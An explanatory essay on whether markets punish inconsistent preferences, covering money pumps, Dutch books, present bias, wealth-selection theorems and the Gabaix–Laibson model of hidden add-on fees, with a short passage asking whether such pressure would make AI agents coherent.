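# Do Markets Punish Inconsistency? Evidence from Consumers and AI Agents

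## What inconsistency is and how others can profit from it

In economics and philosophy, a person is consistent if their choices fit one stable ranking of the options, across situations and over time. Most people are inconsistent. They plan to save and then spend, or plan to exercise and then stay in bed, and firms profit from this inconsistency through add-on fees, subscriptions and gambling. If inconsistency costs people money, it is puzzling that they have not become consistent after losing money for so long. The same puzzle now extends to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Would competition make them consistent when it seems not to have done so for people?

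Whether a person's preferences are consistent depends only on how they fit together, so someone who ranks lottery tickets above dinner every day is consistent. Changing one's mind in response to news is also consistent, as when a runner skips training because of a twisted ankle. At a minimum, the definition rules out rankings that run in a circle. For choices under risk, philosophers add further conditions, which together amount to maximising expected utility. This means that a person gives every outcome a value, weights it by its probability, and takes the option with the highest average.

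### The money pump

The classic argument for consistency is that inconsistent people are easy to exploit. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer offers her C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. She accepts each offer because she prefers the new item to the one she holds. She ends up with A again but $3 poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops the dealer from starting over.

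Circles like this can arise from ordinary ways of comparing things. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of expected utility, describes a new professor choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the higher title when the salaries differ by only $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60.

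An obvious defence is to look ahead. If the woman with A knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. Once she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A and $3 less. She would rather stop at C, so she takes the first trade and refuses the second. She has then paid $1 for something she prefers to what she had.

That defence works only against a dealer who makes the offers in that order. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a dealer who starts by asking for $1 to leave her with A and go away. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to swap it for C. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so turning down B would mean getting C. Since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Her opening choice is therefore between B and A less $1, and she pays the dollar. She could keep A for free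 by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she correctly predicts that she would accept a swap.

The philosophical argument requires that the victim know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Commercial exploitation is a looser idea. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people open to exploitation if a profit-seeking trader can offer them a harmful deal that they will accept. Their example is someone who looks at one earlier buyer of a lottery and buys it if that buyer did well. Such a person loses money even though their preferences are not circular.

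A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs. It is a set of bets that someone with inconsistent probabilities would accept, even though together the bets lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who is 51 percent sure that a statement is true and 51 percent sure that it is false would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1.

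### Present bias

Much of the economic research on inconsistency concerns time. People are time-inconsistent when they make a plan and then, with no new information, prefer to break it when the moment comes. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off, even though waiting adds an hour.

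The standard explanation is present bias, an extra weight on the immediate moment. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write the value of a course of action as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where each u is the pleasure or discomfort felt in one period, δ is ordinary patience, and β is a factor below 1 that shrinks everything later than now. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to the textbook model, in which plans never reverse merely because time has passed.

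Suppose exercising in the morning takes 6 units of effort that day and returns 8 units of health later. Let β be 0.6 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. The evening before, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so β shrinks both, and the exercise has a net value of 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2. This is positive, so the person sets an alarm. In the morning, the effort is immediate and counts in full, but the benefit is still in the future, so the net value is −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2. The person stays in bed and sets the alarm again that evening.

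With a benefit of 8, the person plans to go and then doesn't only if the effort is between 4.8 and 8. Below 4.8 they go, and above 8 they never plan to. So a person with a strong present bias can still behave consistently in most of life and fail to follow through only when the immediate effort is fairly close to the later benefit.

There is decent evidence that real choices look like this. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson 2010) describes an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which 74 percent of people choosing a snack for the following week took fruit, while 70 percent of people choosing for the same day took chocolate. In another experiment, 66 percent picked a lowbrow film for that night, but only 29 percent did so for the second Wednesday ahead. With two colleagues, Laibson also estimated β from household finances and got 0.70, with a standard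 error of 0.11. The households in their data held retirement wealth worth nearly four times their annual income, yet carried credit card debt at an average interest rate of 14 percent. Present bias would explain this puzzling combination, because someone who is patient about the distant future and impatient about today will both save for retirement and borrow on a credit card.

A person can reverse a choice without having inconsistent preferences. Ericson and Laibson point out that someone may prudently take the smaller reward now because promised rewards sometimes fail to arrive, or may have stable preferences but find it unpleasant to resist a treat within reach. They therefore prefer the neutral phrase "present-focused", since calling the behaviour a "bias" assumes it is a mistake. This matters when asking whether markets correct errors, because some apparent errors may not need correcting.

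### Naive and sophisticated people

Two people with the same β can behave very differently depending on what they expect of themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who foresee their bias sophisticated and those who don't naive. A sophisticated exerciser knows in the evening that exercising will be worth −1.2 to them in the morning, so the alarm is pointless. A naive exerciser assumes they will value exercise in the morning as they do the night before, expects −6 + 8 = 2, and is surprised in the morning.

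Most people are probably somewhere in between. Economists model this by assuming that a person's belief about their future β is too high but still below 1. In the exercise example, anyone who believes their future β is above 0.75 will wrongly predict that they will get up. So someone who knows they have a self-control problem but slightly underestimates it can make the same wrong prediction as someone who has never noticed the problem.

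An experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, reviewed in DellaVigna's *Psychology and Economics* (2009), shows this halfway state. Sixty students had 21 days to proofread three texts for pay. Those with no intermediate deadlines earned $5 on average. Those who could set their own binding deadlines earned $13, and those who had to meet evenly spaced ones earned $20. The students with a choice saw the problem and set themselves deadlines, but not strict enough ones.

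A seller can profit from either type. The naive exerciser will pay for morning gym visits that never happen. The sophisticated one might pay for something that makes her go, because a guarantee of going is worth 1.2 to her the evening before. That sale leaves her better off by the standard of her own plan, so a seller can profit from inconsistency without harming anyone. Such commitment products are rare, and people will usually pay little for them, which Ericson and Laibson count among the field's open puzzles.

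Foresight is also different from consistency. The sophisticated exerciser still prefers to stay in bed when morning comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the cost is immediate, as with exercise, a sophisticated person is always at least as well off as a naive one, because she does not keep postponing in the belief that she will act tomorrow. When the reward is immediate, sophistication can leave her worse off, because a person who is sure she will eventually give in to temptation sees less point in holding out now and so gives in sooner than a naive person would. An onlooker cannot always tell the two types apart. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) includes a two-period example in which both make the same poor choice for different reasons.

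### Related errors

Firms profit from many mistakes that have nothing to do with inconsistency, and the evidence often mixes the two. DellaVigna's survey of departures from the textbook model places time inconsistency under preferences, overconfidence under beliefs, and inattention under the way people make decisions. A bank customer who overlooks an overdraft charge may rank accounts consistently but leave out one of the prices. Telling that customer about the charge could solve the problem, but telling the time-inconsistent exerciser about the benefits of exercise would not help, because the exerciser already takes them into account.

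Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, sort the mistakes from the seller's side, by how a customer ends up paying more than expected. The customer may misread the contract, as with the overdraft charge, misjudge their own future behaviour, or misunderstand chance, like a patient who credits a useless treatment because one acquaintance recovered after taking it. Only misjudged behaviour is inherently linked to present bias, and even that link is partial, since mobile phone users who underestimate how much their calling varies from month to month run up charges without any weakness of will. The categories also overlap in practice. A naive customer has both an inconsistent preference and a false belief about it, and a firm's profit may depend more on the belief than on the preference.

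### What the pressure might do

A person who is open to a sure loss may never suffer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the target of a Dutch book can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. But suppose the woman with A, B and C keeps meeting her dealer. After a few rounds, she might notice that she is losing money and learn to settle on a ranking. Or she might never notice, and keep paying until she has little left. Her tastes would still be circular, but she would have less money to spend on them, so they would have less effect on what the market produces and at what price. Economists call this market selection. A third possibility is that the dealer takes only $3 a month from a salary that easily covers it. She would then go on as before, and the dealer would have a steady income and a reason not to explain the loss to her.

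These outcomes would produce different evidence. Under teaching, the same people would choose differently after a loss. Under selection, people would keep their habits but lose wealth to others. If customers have become a source of income, the charges should persist for years, even among experienced customers.

DellaVigna notes that people in markets adapt their habits to the incentives they face and seek out settings that suit them, which should limit the damage from inconsistent choices. He also notes that firms often gain by making these deviations worse, and that people buy houses or choose retirement plans too rarely to learn much from the results. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that competition between sellers protects naive customers from their own mistakes in the simplest cases but often fails to in more complicated ones. All of these arguments assume that inconsistent choices cause losses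 large enough to matter, and the size of those losses is disputed.

The answer matters for AI because some researchers expect exploitation to make any sufficiently capable agent coherent, the usual word for consistent when describing AI agents. In their view, an agent with conflicting goals would keep losing things it values until it or its developer removed the conflict. People seem to be a counterexample, because they are capable and firms have had generations to exploit them, yet Ericson and Laibson still list as an open question why people do not learn to anticipate their own present bias.

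How strong the counterexample is depends on why people stay as they are. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives rough conditions under which the threat of loss would change an agent without outside help. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. A person with a β of 0.6 might meet all of these except the last. She can learn that she will stay in bed, but it is far from clear that she can raise her β to 1. An AI agent's developer can retrain it, which may remove that obstacle. Grace's page adds, however, that a developer with that power would already want the agent's preferences to match the developer's own, so it is less clear that coherence would be a separate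 motive.

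## The view that markets correct inconsistency

Many economists would expect the dealer who trades A, B and C in a circle to lose business. His customer may notice her losses and change how she chooses. A rival may explain the trick to win her business, or a broker may offer to trade for her for a fee. If none of that happens, she grows poorer and her choices affect the market less. Any of these would reduce the effect of inconsistency on markets, but only some would make her more consistent.

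### Survival of the profitable

The argument began with firms. Economists in the 1940s disagreed about whether businesses maximise profits, because businessmen often described doing something simpler. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) replied that how businessmen reason hardly matters. A firm that takes in more than it spends stays open, whatever the reason, and "those who suffer losses disappear".

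Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look far-sighted, although they chose the road by chance. In his business example, wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour for each unit of capital, so the industry has adjusted to the higher wage without any individual firm doing so.

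Milton Friedman took the argument further in 1953, saying that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profits (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey of this literature, *Market Competition and Selection*). Alchian had argued more cautiously that survival requires only a positive profit, which goes to whoever does better than the actual competition, "even if all the competitors loaf". He also warned that a company might last a century through luck rather than skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

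Later work found gaps in Friedman's version. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise expected dividends pay out so much that a run of bad luck eventually bankrupts them. In Blume and Easley's own model, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because relative profits depend on prices, and prices move as firms grow and shrink. Still, market selection is powerful, because a business that keeps losing money has to close unless an outsider funds it. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use Alchian's argument to answer behavioural economists, who study systematic errors in decisions. They argue that firms may well be unable to maximise profits, but markets "adopt" the ones that best fit their environment.

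None of this helps customers by itself. A firm can profit by serving people well or by charging them for things they overlook, and it survives either way. For markets to correct consumers' inconsistency, some pressure has to act on the consumers themselves.

### Buyers who choose at random

The economist Gary Becker thought that a budget partly corrects inconsistency. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), he asked how much of the standard theory of demand would still hold if households had no sensible preferences at all.

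Suppose a household has $100 to spend on bread and milk, each at $1 a unit, and picks at random among all the combinations that use up the money. On average it buys 50 units of bread. If bread then rises to $2, the household can afford at most 50 units, and random picking gives an average of 25. Demand falls, as textbook theory predicts, even though the household never compared its options. It would fall even if the household received an extra $50, enough to buy its old average basket, because the average would then be 37.5 units. A household that always buys 80 units of bread and 20 of milk out of habit would also have to change, because that basket now costs $180.

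Becker's proof assumed that every combination was equally likely. Peck (2006) showed that average demand still slopes downward whatever the probabilities of the random choices. Israel Kirzner, an economist who debated the paper with Becker, raised a different objection. According to Langlois (2009) in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner thought that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, because Becker's consumers still took market prices as given.

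Becker showed that economists can predict total demand without assuming that anyone is consistent, but this does not protect inconsistent people, such as the woman with A, B and C, from losing money. A household that picks at random might pay to swap milk for bread on Monday and pay to swap back on Tuesday, yet its average purchases would still obey the law of demand.

### Lessons, rivals and advisers

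*Behavioral Economics* (Epstein, 2006) makes the case for consumers more directly. Epstein, a law professor, accepts that people are impulsive, bad at probability and too focused on the present, but asks how far they overcome this through experience, feedback, routines and help from others. On his definition, people are rational if they invest in habits and controls that work a bit better than before, even if they don't find the best choice every time.

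Epstein's main example is a standard product worth $20. If everyone thinks it is worth $15, nobody will buy it at a price that covers its cost, so a seller has a reason to build a brand and explain the product's value. If everyone thinks it is worth $25, he concedes that no producer gains by correcting them, but competition still pushes the price down to $20. Too many people still buy it, though. Someone who expects $22 of value from the product but would get only $17 pays $20 and loses $3.

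Epstein thinks even this loss would be temporary. Some customer will work out the truth and tell friends, or the seller of a slightly different product will draw buyers away by "trumpeting the mistake". He also doubts that biases all push the same way, since some buyers are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. A firm that cannot tell them apart may do best to ignore their biases. So he would give credit card customers no special protection beyond laws against misleading them about the terms.

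In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro explained why a rival might inform buyers about the full cost of equipment that needs later purchases, such as parts or repairs. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, but its maker sells it for $60 and recovers the other $40 by overcharging for ink. Owners then print less than they would if ink were sold at cost. Suppose the pages they give up would have been worth $10 more to them than the ink for those pages costs to produce. A rival could sell ink at cost and the printer for $105. Each buyer would be $5 better off and the rival would make $5 per printer, provided that buyers compared the total cost of owning each printer. A paper published by the OECD concludes that firms with low aftermarket prices should advertise them and make lifetime costs easy to compare.

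This is probably the best argument for expecting competition to correct consumers, because it gives a firm a selfish reason to teach them. But it depends on the rival winning the customers it teaches. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, quote Shapiro and disagree with him. They point out that an informed buyer may keep the cheap printer and use less ink, so the rival gains nothing from its advertising.

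People can also pay for help with their decisions. Epstein mentions hiring agents with formal training for difficult decisions, and an investor who trades in circles could hand the account to a manager who doesn't. But this mostly helps people who have already noticed the problem, since others, like the naive exerciser, see no reason to hire anyone.

Alchian himself pointed out limits to learning from losses. For trial and error to lead to the best choice, a person must be able to tell whether each trial succeeded, and each improvement must lead towards the best position without things first getting worse. He compared the learner to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence that economic life meets these conditions was "overwhelmingly unfavorable". Consumer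 decisions probably vary a lot in how well they meet them. An overdraft charge appears on the next statement with a label and an amount, while saving for retirement offers almost no chance to try again.

Lessons, rivals and advisers also mainly correct false beliefs. Epstein bases his confidence on products that "everyone can test and use", where the truth eventually comes out. The sophisticated exerciser has no such false belief to correct, but still stays in bed instead of exercising.

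### How wrong beliefs lose money

Market selection does not require anyone to learn. Suppose Ann and Bob bet against each other on a fair coin. Ann believes the chance of heads is 0.5, while Bob believes it is 0.6. Each has $100 and logarithmic utility, which means a given percentage gain or loss matters equally to them at any level of wealth. People with such preferences divide their money between the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. So Ann puts $50 on each side, while Bob puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. After the toss, they share the $200 in proportion to what each bet on the winning side.

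| Result of the toss | Ann has | Bob has | Bob's wealth relative to Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $90.91 | $109.09 | 1.2 |
| Tails | $111.11 | $88.89 | 0.8 |

They then bet everything again. Each head multiplies Bob's relative wealth by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8, whatever the odds have become. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so Bob loses about 2 percent a toss relative to Ann. In logarithms, the average change is

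½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0204

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Bob has 0.96⁵⁰ of Ann's wealth, or about 13 percent. He will be ahead of Ann if at least 56 of the 100 tosses are heads, which has a probability of about 14 percent. But over 1,000 tosses, his chance of being ahead is less than one in a thousand.

The market's odds change too. At the start, a claim that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. When Bob is down to 13 percent of Ann's wealth, it costs about 51 cents. Bob still thinks it is worth 60 cents, but the price has moved close to the true value because he has too little money left to keep it higher.

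Ann's method is an example of the Kelly rule, the way of betting that makes wealth grow fastest on average. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, someone who bets like Ann eventually owns everything. They also showed that rational investors who are more cautious than Ann bet differently, so their wealth grows more slowly, and they can lose out to someone whose method fits no rational plan.

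*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) removed that complication by letting people choose how much to save. Among equally patient people, those with accurate beliefs then end up with the wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to any economy in which nobody could gain from further trade without someone else losing.

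The reasoning is fairly short. If Ann and Bob can trade claims on every possible future, they will keep trading until neither wants to swap consumption in one future for consumption in another. For any particular sequence of t tosses, this means that

u′_B(c_B) / u′_A(c_A) = K × (δ_A/δ_B)ᵗ × P_A/P_B

Here c is what each person consumes after that sequence, and u′ is how much they value one more dollar of consumption. P is the probability each of them gave the sequence in advance, δ is their patience, and K is a constant set by their starting wealth. If they are equally patient, the δ term equals 1. A fair coin will almost certainly produce sequences that Ann thought far more likely than Bob did, so P_A/P_B grows without limit, and the left side must grow too. Ann's consumption cannot exceed the economy's total output, so an extra dollar never becomes worthless to her. The ratio can therefore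 keep growing only if the value of an extra dollar to Bob grows without limit, which happens as his consumption falls towards zero. This is true however cautious or bold they are.

Bob agrees to this because he is certain that, in the long run, 60 percent of tosses will be heads. The proportion actually settles at 50 percent, but he thinks that will never happen, so he is glad to sell Ann whatever he would own in futures where it does.

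But Bob is consistent. His probabilities add up to 1, his preferences are stable, and no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against him. He loses because he is wrong about the coin. The theorems therefore show markets selecting for accuracy among people who are already consistent. One result in Blume and Easley's survey comes closer to showing that markets reward consistency. All else equal, markets favour people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, over people who update in some other way, as long as the Bayesians initially gave the truth some chance.

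### When the wrong investors survive

The theorems assume equal patience, and this matters a great deal. For repeated events like coin tosses, long-run survival depends on an index

ln δ − D

where D is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), a measure of how wrong a person is. Ann's D is 0 and Bob's is about 0.0204. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share. If Ann's δ is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98, her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.041. Bob now takes over the market despite being wrong about the coin, because he saves more.

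The other main assumption is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event at every future date. Real markets fall well short of this. Blume and Easley give examples of incomplete markets in which investors with accurate beliefs disappear. Optimists bid the price of an asset up so far that investors who value it correctly expect a poor return on saving. These investors sensibly spend more and save less, and over time the optimists come to own everything. Sandroni found, however, that accurate investors with logarithmic utility are favoured even when markets are incomplete.

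J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors are often cited for a stronger claim, that noise traders, who buy and sell on beliefs with no sound basis, can survive and even prosper. In a 1990 model, noise traders earn higher expected returns than accurate investors because they take more risk. Blume and Easley answer that expected returns do not determine whether a trader survives. For example, a gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability has an average return of 5 percent, but someone who wins once and loses once is left with 80 cents for every dollar.

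A second model, from 1991, is harder to dismiss. In it, overconfident traders can come to dominate a market in which prices are fixed from outside. For example, a bet might offer an even chance of winning $1.20 or losing $1. A cautious investor who knows the odds might stake 2 percent of her wealth each time, and would typically grow about 0.2 percent richer a round. An overconfident one who stakes 8 percent would typically grow about 0.4 percent richer. His overconfidence offsets the kind of caution that limits her growth, although if he staked 20 percent he would typically lose money. Blume and Easley object that with fixed prices, the two are not really trading with each other. If overconfident people came to own most of the market, their beliefs would move prices and accurate traders could bet against them. This objection seems right for a large financial market in the long run, but less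 relevant to a small investor whose trades don't affect the price.

Even when selection works as the theorems say, it favours the least mistaken person present. If the only two bettors on a fair coin put the probability of heads at 0.59 and 0.4, the first will eventually own nearly everything, and the price of a bet that pays $1 on heads will settle near 59 cents. While both still have money, their errors partly cancel out in the price. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises the standard models because in them the market selects the single most accurate agent and so loses the benefit of balancing opposite biases.

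### How present-biased savers fall behind

Present bias reduces wealth through saving, even when a person's beliefs about investments are correct. The theorems do not include it, but a simple calculation shows the effect. Take two people with logarithmic utility who live entirely off their wealth, earn the same return and have a δ of 0.96 a year. The one without present bias spends 4 percent of her wealth each year and keeps 96 percent. The other has a β of 0.7, the value that Laibson and his colleagues estimated from household finances. The share he keeps is

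βδ / (1 − δ + βδ) = 0.672 / 0.712 ≈ 0.944

He keeps 94.4 percent, so his wealth falls by about 1.7 percent a year relative to hers. After 40 years he has roughly half as much as she does. With this kind of utility, the result is the same whether he is naive or sophisticated, so foresight alone would not help him keep up.

He falls behind because he saves less, not because he is inconsistent. A person with no present bias and a δ of 0.944 would never break a plan, yet would keep the same share of wealth and fall behind at the same rate. Someone with the opposite inconsistency, a β of 1.2, would always plan to enjoy their money next year and then put it off again. They would keep 96.6 percent and slowly overtake the consistent saver. This kind of selection favors people who save a lot, and it works against present bias only because present bias reduces saving.

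### New wages every month

Ann, Bob and the two savers live on their wealth alone, but most households live mainly on wages. A household that takes home $4,000 a month and loses $60 of it to avoidable charges pays $14,400 over 20 years. If it could have earned 5 percent interest on that money, it ends up about $24,700 poorer than a similar household that avoided the charges. But it still takes home $4,000 the next month, so it remains as good a customer as before.

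The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that people can sell their future income. Bob vanishes from the market because he sells his claims on the futures that occur, including any wages he would have received in them. Real workers cannot sell the next 30 years of their pay. Lenders limit what workers can borrow, and bankruptcy courts cancel some of what they owe. These limits protect people like Bob from ruin, which also keeps them in the market. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that restrictions on trade, including borrowing limits, can improve welfare when people hold different beliefs.

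Alchian wrote in a footnote that his remarks on maximising profit applied equally to consumers maximising their satisfaction. But his survival test is harder to apply to consumers, because a firm that makes losses year after year eventually closes, while a household that wastes part of its income just has less to enjoy.

Selection among households is also slow. In the savings example, the present-biased person's relative wealth took 40 years, about a working life, to halve, and by then a new generation had started earning and spending. The shift in wealth did not change how anyone made choices.

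That can be enough to correct the price of a share, because investors move prices in proportion to the money they put in. But a shop or a bank depends on what its customers spend each month. A customer who has run out of savings still pays the full overdraft fee, and may well pay it more often.

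## The view that competition preserves inconsistency: add-on pricing

When the UK Treasury surveyed bank customers for a report published in 2000, about half said they had no idea what their own bank charged for common services, even though a bank with a low overdraft fee could advertise it and win customers from banks with high ones. Gabaix and Laibson, who cite the survey, describe the same ignorance among printer owners. Over a printer's life, the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer, but only 3 percent of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, finding that cost took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding any other information about the printer.

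If all customers thought about fees, they would assume that a hidden fee was high. The bank with the lowest fee would therefore publish it, then the bank with the next lowest, and so on until hardly any bank had a reason to hide its fee. In Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 model, firms can keep hiding the fee if enough customers never think about it, even when many firms compete and advertising is free.

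### The hotel example

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. A typical guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. A guest who plans ahead can avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car, but she would pay $10 to avoid the inconvenience.

The model has three stages:

1. Each hotel sets a price for the room and a price for the extras, and decides whether to advertise the second price or hide it.
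2. Guests choose a hotel. A share α of them are "myopic" and compare only room prices, unless an advertisement makes them think about the extras. The others are sophisticated. They expect any hidden price to be as high as possible, and can make other arrangements in advance at a cost of e, which is $10 here.
3. Guests arrive and see the price of the extras. Anyone who has not made other arrangements pays it. The most a hotel can charge at this point is p̄, which is $20 here, because at a higher price guests would find a last-minute alternative or complain.

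Suppose that every hotel hides the price of its extras and charges the full $20. Under perfect competition, hotels cut the room price until they make no profit overall. If c is the cost of supplying a room, the room price is therefore

p = c − αp̄

With α at 0.6, the room price is 100 − 0.6 × 20 = $88. A myopic guest pays $108 in total, so the hotel earns $8 on her. A sophisticated guest pays only $88, so the hotel loses $12 on her. She also puts up with $10 of inconvenience, which brings her total burden to $98. Out of ten guests, the hotel earns $48 on the six myopic ones and loses the same amount on the four sophisticated ones, so it breaks even.

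Now an honest rival offers rooms at $100 with all extras included, and advertises that other hotels charge $20 for them. Myopic guests who miss the advertisement compare $88 with $100 and take the cheaper room. Guests who read it become sophisticated and realise that they can take the $88 room and avoid the extras, for the equivalent of $98 in total, so they don't choose the rival either. To attract them, the rival would have to charge less than $98 for a room that costs it $100 to provide.

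The other hotels also cannot get rid of their unprofitable sophisticated guests. A hotel that raised its room price to deter them would also lose its myopic guests, who choose by room price alone.

### The curse of debiasing

The same comparison gives the general rule. An educated guest bears c − αp̄ + e at a hotel that hides its prices, and c at the honest one. She prefers the first whenever αp̄ is greater than e, or

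α > e/p̄

In the example the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. Above it, hiding prices is an equilibrium, meaning that no hotel can gain by changing its policy alone. This is because a firm that teaches a customer to avoid hidden charges makes her less profitable to itself, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing. If a hotel explains the extras to one of its own myopic guests, its $8 profit on her becomes a $12 loss. If a rival explains them, she stays at the same hotel and spends $10 less, but no firm can collect any of that gain.

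Below the threshold, Shapiro is right that an honest rival can profit by informing buyers. Suppose α is 0.4 and all hotels hide their prices for extras. The room price is then $92, and avoiding the extras brings a sophisticated guest's total cost to $102. A rival can charge $92 for the room, advertise its extras at $9, and make $1 on each guest who buys both. Once hotels compete this way, they end up charging $90 for the room and $10 for the extras. Avoiding the extras would cost a guest as much as buying them, so everyone buys them and pays $100.

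| Myopic share (α) | Room price | Price of extras | Myopic guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Waste per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $80 | $20 | $100 | (none present) | $0 |
| 0.8 | $84 | $20 | $104 | $94 | $2 |
| 0.6 | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 | $4 |
| 0.4 | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The waste comes from sophisticated guests, who each spend $10 worth of effort avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. They make up 1 − α of all guests, so the average loss per guest is (1 − α)e. The rest of the hidden charge is a transfer between guests. Compared with honest pricing at $100, each myopic guest in the third row loses $8 and each sophisticated guest gains $2. The average loss is therefore 0.6 × $8 − 0.4 × $2 = $4, as shown in the table.

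In the first row, where every guest is myopic, none loses anything, because the hotel returns the whole $20 through a cheaper room. Myopic guests lose only when other guests avoid the extras. This makes partial education harmful. If a campaign reduces the myopic share from 0.8 to 0.6, the guests it reaches save money, but the bill for the remaining myopic guests rises from $104 to $108 and the waste doubles. Sarver (2024), in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model, makes the same point and adds that naive customers would have little reason to ask for political change, because none of them thinks they are naive and so all believe they gain from the transfer.

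### When hiding prices fails

Forgetting about parking or overlooking an overdraft charge is not in itself inconsistent. But Gabaix and Laibson say their results also hold when customers know the price of an extra and underestimate how much they will use it, like someone who takes out a credit card expecting never to borrow on it. A naive person with present bias makes this mistake. The model then explains why no lender would correct the person's forecast, though a correct forecast alone might not stop the borrowing.

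The curse also requires that informed customers can avoid the charge with fairly little inconvenience. If the inconvenience were worth $15 instead of $10, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If nobody could avoid the $20 charge, every guest would pay $80 plus $20 whether or not the hotel revealed it, and Sarver's slides show that a rival would gain nothing by revealing it. But the guests wouldn't lose anything either, as long as they all wanted a room at $100.

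For extras that people buy in varying amounts, such as ink, Gabaix and Laibson derive a more general test. They divide the subsidy that informed customers get from uninformed ones by the value lost when informed customers cut back on the overpriced extra. Firms keep hiding the extra's price if this ratio is above 1. In the hotel example, the ratio is αp̄/e, which is 1.2 when α is 0.6 and 0.8 when α is 0.4. If informed printer owners bought as much ink as everyone else, they would receive no subsidy, and the honest rival would win them over.

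The model also assumes that everyone buys one room whatever happens. But some people who buy a $50 printer wouldn't have bought one if they had known the cost of the ink. A rival that advertised the true cost would lead some of these people not to buy a printer at all, so it has even less reason to advertise that cost.

Two markets with the same costs and customers could have quite different pricing, depending on how they started. Suppose α is 0.6 and half of the myopic guests would notice an advertisement about extras. If every hotel hides its prices for extras, no hotel gains by being the first to reveal them. But if other hotels already advertise theirs, only 30 percent of guests are still myopic, which is below the threshold, so no hotel gains by going back to high hidden charges.

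Outsiders don't sell the product, so they can teach customers without worrying about the curse of debiasing. Gabaix and Laibson mention magazines such as *Consumer Reports*, but warn that some advisers have bad incentives too. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managing investments, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine. Customers may also learn from paying a fee, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees.

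### When deception is profitable

The hotels in the example make no profit from their hidden charges, because competition forces them to pass the income on through cheaper rooms. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, ask what happens when the advertised price cannot fall far enough to pass on all of this income. For example, a credit card company that paid people to open accounts would attract many who took the money and never used the card. Mutual funds are limited by a US law of 1940, which stops them from giving new investors a discount at the expense of existing ones.

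Suppose a product costs $100 to supply, the visible price cannot go below $80, and firms can add a hidden charge of up to $40 that buyers cannot avoid. Each firm charges $120 in total and makes $20 on every sale. If four firms share the market equally, each makes an average of $5 per customer across the whole market. A firm that reveals the hidden charges can win all the customers, but it can charge them no more than the product is worth to them.

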